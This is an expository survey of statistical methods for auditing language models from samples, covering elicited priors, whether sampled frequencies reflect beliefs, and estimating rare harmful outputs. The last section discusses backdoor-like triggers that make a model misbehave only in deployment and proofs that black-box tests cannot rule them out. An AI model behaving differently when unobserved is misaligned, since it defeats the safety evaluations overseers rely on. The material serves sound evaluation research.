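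A model's stated confidence is a random output, so one reply is only one sample of it. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths asked four models from 2023 or earlier for the same probabilities five times each. The replies varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. An auditor therefore needs more repetitions for questions where the average is near 0.5.

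*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared many sampling-based methods for estimating uncertainty in free-text answers, using three question sets. Methods that test whether answers entail one another generally ranked errors better than methods that measure distances between numerical representations of the answers. According to the paper, many of these scores are not probabilities, so an entropy of 0.90 can't be read as a particular chance of error until someone has checked it against questions with known answers.

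Uncertainty is harder to estimate for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty measures taken in the middle of a run did little to predict failure. They became informative only near the end, when a warning may come too late to help.

### Chains of answers

The procedures described so far repeat the same prompt. Another family of methods builds each prompt from the previous answer. Psychologists developed these methods to study people's prior distributions, the probabilities they assign to possibilities before seeing evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied one of them to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

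To elicit a prior over men's lifespans, a program tells the model a man's current age and asks how long he will live. If the answer is 80, the program picks a random age between 1 and 80 and asks the same question about a man of that age. The successive answers form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. With h for a hypothesis, such as a lifespan, and d for the data, such as a current age, the chance of moving from h to h′ is

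T(h′|h) = Σ p(d|h) p(h′|d),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The program supplies p(d|h) and the model supplies p(h′|d).

The method assumes that the model answers like a Bayesian who samples. It must give each answer with probability p(h′|d), proportional to p(d|h′)p(h′), where p(h′) is its prior and p(d|h′) is the same rule that the program uses to generate data. If so, a hypothesis drawn from the prior is still distributed according to the prior after one more step:

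Σ p(h) T(h′|h) = Σ p(d) p(h′|d) = p(h′).

Under mild conditions, the chain therefore settles on the prior wherever it starts.

Suppose a model's prior gives a coin an 80 percent chance of being fair and a 20 percent chance of having two heads, and each prompt reports one toss. After heads, the model should answer "fair" with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. After tails, it should always answer "fair". A chain that starts at "two heads" gives "fair" with probability 0.667 at the first step, 0.778 at the second and 0.796 at the third. This probability approaches the prior of 0.8, so an auditor can estimate the prior without asking the model for it.

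Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at temperature 1. For six everyday quantities, including film lengths and cake baking times, the most common final answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. For future events, the median final answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions, and 2050 for a Mars colony. Each prompt about superhuman AI gave a year in which human-level AI had arrived.

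One experiment gives modest support for using an elicited prior to predict a model's other answers. Researchers elicited GPT-4's prior over how strongly one thing causes another, then used it to predict the model's judgments in new cases. Where a cause produced an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. Where the cause prevented the effect, the correlations were 0.79 for the elicited prior and 0.72 for the uniform prior, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

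### When a chain settles on something else

With coin tosses, GPT-4's chains ended mostly near 0 or 100 percent heads, as if its prior favored completely biased coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) points out that a model with no prior could produce the same result by repeating the observed proportion. After seeing 3 heads in 10 tosses, such a model predicts 30 heads in 100. The program then makes 10 tosses of a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads, might get 4 heads, and reports that to the model. The number of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, and then stays there. Since the drift favors neither direction, a chain that starts at 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30 percent of the time.

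The drift is fast enough to matter within 12 steps. If θ is the current proportion, the average of θ(1 − θ) shrinks by 10 percent per step, so after 12 steps 28 percent of it is left and many chains are already at or near 0 or 1.

Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different values and comparing where they end, and they tried this on six models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the start almost exactly as the copying model predicts. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and for the Claude models it was centred on a fair coin. When the chains were about lifespans, all six models passed the check.

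Chains must pass this check for their results to reflect a model's prior, but passing is not sufficient. GPT-4o's coin chains ended at 100 percent heads from every start, but this does not reflect a prior under which every coin lands heads. Cui and Yu trace the result to GPT-4o's avoidance of the answer "0 heads," which kept the chains from settling at that end but not at the other. A chain can also fail the check merely because it was too short for the influence of its starting point to fade.

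The forecasts about future events have another weakness. The program drew the year of human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and the model's last answer for superhuman AI. The chain recovers a prior only if the model answers as though the years were drawn this way, which the prompt did not mention. If the model just adds a few years to the date it is given, the final distribution depends mainly on the program's rule.

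### Choosing between two options

A chain can also recover a category, such as the colours a model associates with strawberries. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, represent a colour by its hue, saturation and lightness. At each step the program proposes a random change to the current colour x, giving x′, and asks GPT-4 which of the two better matches a strawberry. The choice becomes the current colour. The chain settles on the category distribution p if proposals are symmetric, meaning that x′ is as likely to follow x as the reverse, and if the model chooses x′ with probability

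p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x)).

A colour three times as typical of strawberries as its rival must therefore be chosen 75 percent of the time. If the model always picked the better match, the chain would settle on the single best colour, and the category would look far too narrow. Lowering the temperature also narrows the category. If the rule holds at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the chain ends up sampling colours in proportion to the squares of their original probabilities, which is the same sharpening as before with α = 2.

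The researchers ran four chains of 500 steps for each of six objects and compared the results with colours chosen by people. They also tried asking GPT-4 for a colour directly, asking it whether random colours matched the object, and having it fill in one missing number of a colour at a time. The two-option chains came closest to the human distribution for four of the six objects, but the distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The distances are large partly because the samples were small. The comparison divided the colours into 1,800 cells, and each chain supplied only 500 samples. Successive samples in a chain are also similar, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent ones. Even a close match with people would not have shown that the method recovered GPT-4's own distribution, which might differ from theirs.

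Prompt wording affects chains at every step, so a small bias can accumulate. The program randomized the order of the two colours, which prevents a preference for "Option A" from favouring either the old colour or the new one. Randomization could not remove the influence of the opening instruction, which described GPT-4 as a participant in a colour judgment task. The coin prompts likewise included an instruction to imagine taking part in a psychology experiment. Either instruction may lead a model to output its prediction of what a human participant would say. An auditor could test for this by running the chains again without the instruction.

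## Are sampled frequencies a model's beliefs?

If a model answers "yes" in 60 percent of its runs, it is usually a mistake to report that it believes "yes" with probability 0.6. The frequency depends both on what the model has learned about the question and on how it turns that knowledge into an answer. For the strongest current models, the probability they state when asked is better evidence of belief, and auditors can test it using only samples.

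### Four quantities that can differ

A hypothetical model runs at temperature 0.5 and answers without a reasoning trace. When an auditor repeatedly asks it to flip a fair coin, it answers "heads" 80 percent of the time, but it replies 0.5 when asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads.

| Quantity | Access needed | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model answers "heads" | Independent samples | 0.80 |
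| The probability it states when asked | Independent samples | 0.50 |
| Its next-token probability for "heads" | Logit access | 0.67 |
| What its internal state encodes | Weights | 0.55 |

All four numbers can be correct at once. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises a next-token probability of 0.67 to a frequency of 0.80. The stated probability comes from a different prompt, and nothing in the model's design forces it to match the others. The last number comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, so it also depends on that training.

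Real models show gaps of this size. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was asked for a coin flip 200 times answered "heads" 85 percent of the time.

### The case for treating samples as beliefs

Some psychologists think that people judge probabilities by drawing samples in their minds. Zhu and Griffiths apply one such theory, the Bayesian Sampler, to language models. It assumes that a person has an underlying probability θ for an event, draws N mental samples from it, and combines them with a prior that pulls the judgment towards 0.5. The average judgment is then

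N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β),

where β sets the strength of the prior. With N = 8, β = 1 and θ = 0.8, the average stated probability is 0.74. The samples themselves average 0.8, so under this theory they represent the underlying belief better than the stated number does.

Researchers who use chains of answers to elicit priors make a similar assumption. But the theory's samples are internal, and people asked for their best guess don't usually report a random one. An auditor who applies the theory to a language model has to assume that each written answer is a sample from the model's belief rather than a decision based on it.

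### What training does to the probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that this assumption fails for many uses of modern models. They distinguish distribution estimation (reproducing how often each outcome occurs) from response prediction (giving the single best response). Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. A model that always predicts heads is right 70 percent of the time, while one that predicts heads in 70 percent of its answers is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A model trained to be accurate should therefore always answer "heads", and it would give the same answers if the coin landed heads 99 percent of the time.

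Each stage of training has a different goal. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its training text. Instruction tuning teaches it the distribution of helpful responses, and preference tuning rewards the responses that people like best. A model could maximize that reward by always giving the top-scoring response, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution. The model's sampled frequencies are a compromise between these goals.

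Frequencies in text can also differ from frequencies in the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They recommend explicitly asking the model for a probability when the user wants to know how likely an event is. They also warn that the answer depends heavily on the model's quality and that the stated probabilities may not sum to 1.

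*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers to probability questions with the probabilities they assign when completing text. The explicit test is a multiple-choice question, such as the chance that two dice sum to 7. The implicit test gives the model an unfinished sentence, "The sum of their faces is equal to", and compares its next-token probabilities with the true chances. Models did well on the explicit questions, but their next-token probabilities often diverged from the true chances, and irrelevant earlier events could shift their predictions.

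Wagner and Abend's reasoning implies that some of this divergence is not a fault, because a good predictor should favour the most likely outcome by more than its true probability. One of Mondal and colleagues' cases is harder to excuse. They gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers who did and did not work in surgical wards. When asked for the probability that a worker named Sam had anxiety, the model assigned 99.96 percent probability to the correct option, which was "11 percent". In an open conversation using the same statistics, it named anxiety as the most prevalent condition, then calculated 10.54 percent for anxiety and 14.56 percent for burnout. A good predictor would have named burnout. The model gave its answer before doing the calculation, so a reasoning trace might have prevented the error.

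### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

If a user asks for a random draw, always giving the most likely outcome is wrong. Tests that ask models to sample from a known distribution therefore avoid the ambiguity between estimating and predicting. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, which used uniform random numbers and sentences from a small artificial grammar. Instruction tuning made the samples less accurate, as one would expect from Wagner and Abend's account.

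Later models still have this problem. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to output 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, using 100 separate calls for each probability, and every model it tested failed. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7 percent. When it gave one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. With 1,000 samples, a statistical test can detect a coin that lands heads 54 percent of the time, so a failure may not mean a large error.

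Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, measured the size of the errors. They first showed Llama-3.1-70B sets of zeros and ones generated by ordinary software, and it was good at rejecting wrong claims about the probability used to generate them. They then asked the model to produce samples itself, making 100 separate requests for each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. The observed frequency was off by an average of 22 percentage points when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and by 11 points when it stated the probabilities of both outcomes, with 0 first. Both prompts describe the same distribution, so the gap between these errors does not reflect a difference in what the model had reason to believe about it.

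Xiao and colleagues reduced the error with a method called verbalized rejection sampling:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1.
2. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the proposed value.
3. The model decides whether to accept the value. The procedure repeats until there are enough accepted values.

To produce 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the model should accept every 1 and about 43 percent of the zeros. The model still has to make a random decision, but the outside coin supplies some of the randomness, so errors in the model's acceptance rate have less effect on the output. If the model accepts 53 percent of the zeros, the share of ones falls only from 70 to 65 percent.

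Averaged over four phrasings, the method cut the error from 16 to 6 points for Llama and from 20 to 5 for Qwen-2.5 72B. For GPT-4.1-nano, the error fell only from 21 to 11. With 100 draws, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points by chance, so the best results are fairly close to the target.

A model can also get the overall frequencies about right when its next-token probabilities are very different from them. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write lists of hundreds of numbers from a stated distribution. In one task, the number 4 had probability 0.2 and the other digits from 1 to 9 had probability 0.1 each. For four of the models, including DeepSeek-v3, the next-token probabilities at each step had an average total variation distance of 0.78 from this target, but the frequencies in the finished lists were only 0.11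 away. These models gave nearly all the probability to one digit at each step, and that digit changed so that the list as a whole roughly matched the target. For the other four, including GPT-4o, the next-token probabilities were closer to the target, at an average distance of 0.43, and the lists were 0.14 away.

A model that balances its lists in this way cannot do so when each number comes from a separate request, because it does not see the earlier numbers. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that separate requests did worse. A single next-token probability can therefore be a poor guide both to the frequencies in a list and to what the model can report about the distribution.

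Developers can train models to control their randomness better. After fine-tuning on prompts that asked for one random number from a stated distribution, Qwen3-14B put about 40 percent of its probability on Wednesday when asked for a random weekday, down from about 80 percent. Models also improved on kinds of distribution left out of the training, although some became worse at grade-school mathematics. The weekday frequencies seem to have changed because the model learned a skill, not because its beliefs about weekdays changed.

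### What else a belief might require

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model trained to predict text could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could help it predict. They compare it to an investor who cares only about profit but needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn it. Some critics reject talk of belief altogether because a language model only predicts which words follow which, and Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

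They also warn against relying on a model's own report of its beliefs, since the model may produce a reasonable-sounding reply without drawing on any internal record. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation helps guide what the model does. An auditor with only samples cannot inspect a representation, but can test whether the model's answers are coherent and whether they predict its choices.

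Coherence alone does not show that a probe tracks truth. The probabilities a probe assigns to "this statement is true and widely believed" and to its negation should sum to 1, just as they should for plain truth, so a probe could be perfectly coherent while tracking popularity. Levinstein and Herrmann saw a cruder version of this when they trained probes on LLaMA 30B to give a statement and its negation probabilities summing to 1. The probes were highly consistent but only 50 to 57 percent accurate (the minimum possible is 50 percent), and they had mostly learned to detect "not" and similar negations.

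Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities read from models' internal states were rarely exactly coherent, but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. It describes these probabilities as estimates, not direct observations of a unique set of beliefs.

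### Coherence across related questions

The answers to any single prompt form a coherent distribution automatically, because their frequencies must sum to 1. A test of coherence has to compare answers to different prompts. For any two events A and B, for example,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Zhu and Griffiths tested this identity and others on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models, using 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models nearly satisfied identities with the same number of terms on each side, like this one, but systematically violated the others. People show the same pattern, and the Bayesian Sampler explains it.

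Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for both and 0.5 for at least one. With N = 8 and β = 1, the average stated values are 0.34, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.50. Both sides of the identity then equal 0.76, so the distortion doesn't show. Now take the identity

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B).

The left side is 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60 and the right side is 0.50. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy the first identity, so auditors should include some identities with different numbers of terms on the two sides. The example also shows that incoherent statements can come from a coherent underlying belief.

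Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a more demanding test on seven recent models. Each prompt supplied some records, such as the past accuracy of a news source, and the model had to judge a claim whose probability depended on something unstated, such as whether the source was careful. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of the claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim in each case. Suppose a model gives 0.7 for a careful source, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its direct answer should then be

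0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

If it gives 0.80 instead, the gap is 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The average gap was 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and between 0.15 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) and 0.37 (Claude Haiku 5.5) for the other models. For the first two models, the gap in probability averaged less than 2 percentage points.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps tended to stay on the same side of zero, so repeating the question would not remove them. Haiku and DeepSeek also showed substantial lasting inconsistency. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so an auditor can treat a large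 gap as a warning sign even when nobody knows the true probability.

Separate calls are important in tests like this because, within one conversation, a model can use its earlier answers to make later ones consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes coherence across independent conversations from the weaker property of coherence within one.

Other researchers test whether a model's beliefs change sensibly in response to new data. A Bayesian's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing that data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models violated this rule in earlier experiments with synthetic data. But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models came closer to updating as Bayes' theorem requires.

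### Predicting choices

A stated probability would be of little interest if it were unrelated to what the model did. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks.

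One of their tests checks whether the stated probability contains all of the model's information about the patient. For example, a model may give many patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama.

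Another test is whether choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one. According to Yamin and colleagues, passing would show that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its beliefs.

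Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could explain a model's choices. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets. They then fitted one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict outputs they had held back.

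For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other outputs provided together. The predictions also held for new subjects and new ways of posing the decision, so it is less likely that the fitted number merely summarized patterns within one task.

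Weaker models were more sensitive to framing. For a model that maximizes its expected points, an instruction to act when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. But GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper shows, stayed close to the instructed threshold in each framing.

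These results count against reading frequencies as beliefs. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever their fitted belief passed a threshold. If such a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 40 percent, it will nearly always recommend a test when the threshold is one third and almost never when it is one half. The frequency of "yes" drops from near 1 to near 0 even though the belief is the same.

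When a model reasons before answering, separate runs can reach different views. Smolin and Wilder sampled five reasoning traces from two models for each of 30 cases per subject, then asked for a probability several times after each trace. Differences between traces explained about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. If 60 percent of traces leave a model convinced of "yes" and the rest leave it convinced of "no", the marginal probability of "yes" is 0.6, even though no single run was 60 percent confident.

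Whether a number that predicts behaviour counts as a belief is partly a philosophical question. Interpretationists hold that having a belief just means behaving in ways that the belief predicts well. On that view, Smolin and Wilder's evidence is close to what is needed to show that models have beliefs. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

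### Checks before calling a number a belief

An auditor with only samples can check whether the number stays about the same when the question is reworded, is consistent with the answers to related questions, and predicts the model's choices in separate conversations. The table shows the results when researchers applied these checks to models' stated probabilities.

| Check | Passed or came close | Did clearly worse |
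|---|---|---|
| Similar answer under a different framing (Yamin and colleagues) | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
| Coherence across related questions (Potash) | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Prediction of choices (Smolin and Wilder) | The most capable of nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra | Small models such as Gemma 3 4B |

The three experiments have no model in common, so none has passed all the checks. The results also cover fairly narrow tasks, mostly one-off judgments about events with two possible outcomes. They justify saying that a strong model's stated probability works like a belief in tasks of this kind, under the researchers' settings.

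An auditor who wants to make the same claim about a frequency would have to run the checks on frequencies, and questions with only two outcomes can give a false pass. Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.6 chance of passing and always answers with its best guess. It answers "yes" every time to "Will the bill pass?" and "no" every time to "Will the bill fail?", so the two frequencies of "yes" sum to 1, as they should, though neither matches the model's 0.6 or 0.4. Using three outcomes can expose the problem. If the model gives three election candidates chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the auditor asks separately whether each one will win, it answers "no" every time, and the frequencies of "yes" sum to 0 instead of 1.

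## What can be said about outputs too rare to appear in the samples?

If a harmful output never appears in an audit, the auditor can put an upper limit on its probability, but can't tell whether the true figure is just below that limit or a billion times smaller. Learning more requires something besides the count, such as a trend across prompts, the model's own probabilities or an analysis of its weights.

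### The rule of three

If an output has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, the auditor finds the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an output does not occur in 10,000 independent samples, the rule of three puts its probability below about 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that the count is zero, would give a limit of only about 1.2 percent. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen mass is little help here, because it gives the total probability of all unseen outputs, most of which may be harmless.

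A limit of 0.03 percent allows up to 3,000 harmful outputs a day from a service that handles ten million requests. To lower the limit to one a day, the auditor would need 30 million samples, none of them harmful.

The limit also holds only for the prompts that the auditor sampled. If all 10,000 samples came from one prompt, the limit covers only that prompt. If each came from a different prompt, drawn at random from a log of real conversations, it covers the average over that log. Even if a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 of the log always produced the harmful output, the audit would have a 37 percent chance of missing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewrites of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

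They also measured how much a single reply can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get around safety training. For each request, they generated one reply with greedy decoding and 10,000 at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled the replies. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
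|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests even if every reply were harmless. This judge seems to err less often, since an error rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to explain Olmo's entire figure. Unless the judge is much worse at assessing the other models' replies, most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models is real.

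### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

The rule of three applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the tests, so a behaviour that is rare in tests may be common in use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

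Srivastava proves a lower bound on the auditor's error in such cases. Some set of inputs, the trigger, switches the model to unsafe behaviour. A test input belongs to the trigger with probability at most ε, and an input in actual use belongs to it with probability at least δ. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor draws m test inputs, sees the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. Whatever method the auditor chooses, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

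(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With ε = 0.0001, m = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, this is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically outside the trigger. In this example, the safe model does no harm and the unsafe one has an average harm of 0.5. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 test inputs belongs to the trigger, in which case the auditor sees the same results from either model. An auditor who then reports 0 is off by 0.5 if the model is unsafe, and one who reports 0.25 is off by 0.25 either way. A slightly tighter argument replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2, which raises the bound to about 0.23.

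More samples lower the original bound, which falls to 0.006 with 30,000 test inputs. By the rule of three, if each sample has probability ε of containing the trigger, about 3/ε samples give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For ε = 0.001, Srivastava calculates 2,996 queries.

The result depends on the unsafe model giving no sign of its behaviour outside the trigger. If it were even slightly odd on ordinary inputs, the auditor would have something to detect. It also depends on the auditor having no access to the inputs that occur in use. An auditor who could sample those would meet this trigger about every second time. (Srivastava also assumes that safe and unsafe outputs on trigger inputs have nothing in common, but the bound doesn't need this, since more similar outputs would only be harder to tell apart.)

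None of this shows that real models have such triggers or that an auditor should expect them. The theorem limits what an auditor can rule out from test samples. It covers the worst case among all models that fit the description, and Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models need not fit it.

A second theorem covers auditors who choose each input based on earlier outputs. Its bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers, which is too small to matter much in practice. The bound is so small because the proof spreads the trigger randomly over all inputs, so on average it is as rare in use as in tests. Under a cryptographic assumption, Srivastava also constructs triggers that are always present in use but that no efficient auditor can find without a secret.

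### Extrapolating from the most extreme prompts

A more optimistic approach assumes that how often test prompts produce harmful replies can help predict whether more dangerous prompts exist. If some test prompts produce a harmful reply one time in a million and a few do so one time in ten thousand, a larger set of prompts will probably include some that do so more often still. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases a forecast on this idea.

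Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

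As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent's size has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the points lie on a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 percent.

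The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety audit.

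Most of these experiments used logit access, because the researchers read off the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They also tried a samples-only version on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of 10,000 prompts, they drew 100 replies and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. If fewer than ten prompts for a substance produced any such reply, they drew 500 replies per prompt. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. This task was easier, though, since a reply needs a probability of around 1 percent to show up reliably in 100 samples.

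Even with the smallest number of replies per prompt, this experiment took a million outputs. The method also works only if the behaviour has already appeared in replies to about ten prompts. An auditor with only samples can therefore use it to predict how bad the worst prompts will be, but not to estimate the probability of a behaviour that has never appeared.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and deployment come from the same distribution, and they forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. A trigger of the kind in Srivastava's theorem would make the forecast wrong, because it would fall far from the line that the ordinary prompts follow. Users who adapt their prompts to the model could have a similar effect.

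### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the model in question and q(x) its probability under an altered model that misbehaves more often. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

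P(harmful) = the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over outputs x drawn from q.

An output's weight is p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose that the original model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 times and the altered model once in ten, with every harmful reply 10,000 times as likely as before. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001. About 100 of 1,000 replies from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate of the original model's harmful rate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a typical relative error of about 10 percent. An auditor would need ten million replies from the original model to get the same precision by counting the harmful ones.

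In practice, the weights vary from one output to another, and the method can fail badly if the altered model's harmful replies differ from the original's. If half of the original's probability of a harmful reply comes from replies that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and the auditor won't be able to detect the error from the data.

The importance weights also require both models' probabilities for the same complete output, so the auditor needs logit access to the original model. If the auditor can see the reasoning trace, the weight can be computed on the whole transcript, which avoids an intractable sum over all possible traces. Prefix sampling is a poor substitute for logit access because a rare output usually contains at least one very unlikely token.

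*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models as low probability estimation. The paper estimated how often a random input would make a given token the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers, for tokens whose true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted each by its probability, did best overall. For the rarest tokens, however, the search could fail to find any such input, which made the estimate zero.

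Their alternative, activation extrapolation, used the network's internal states. One version splits the state for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial states. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the parts are not independent and that, in practice, the method tends to overestimate rare events.

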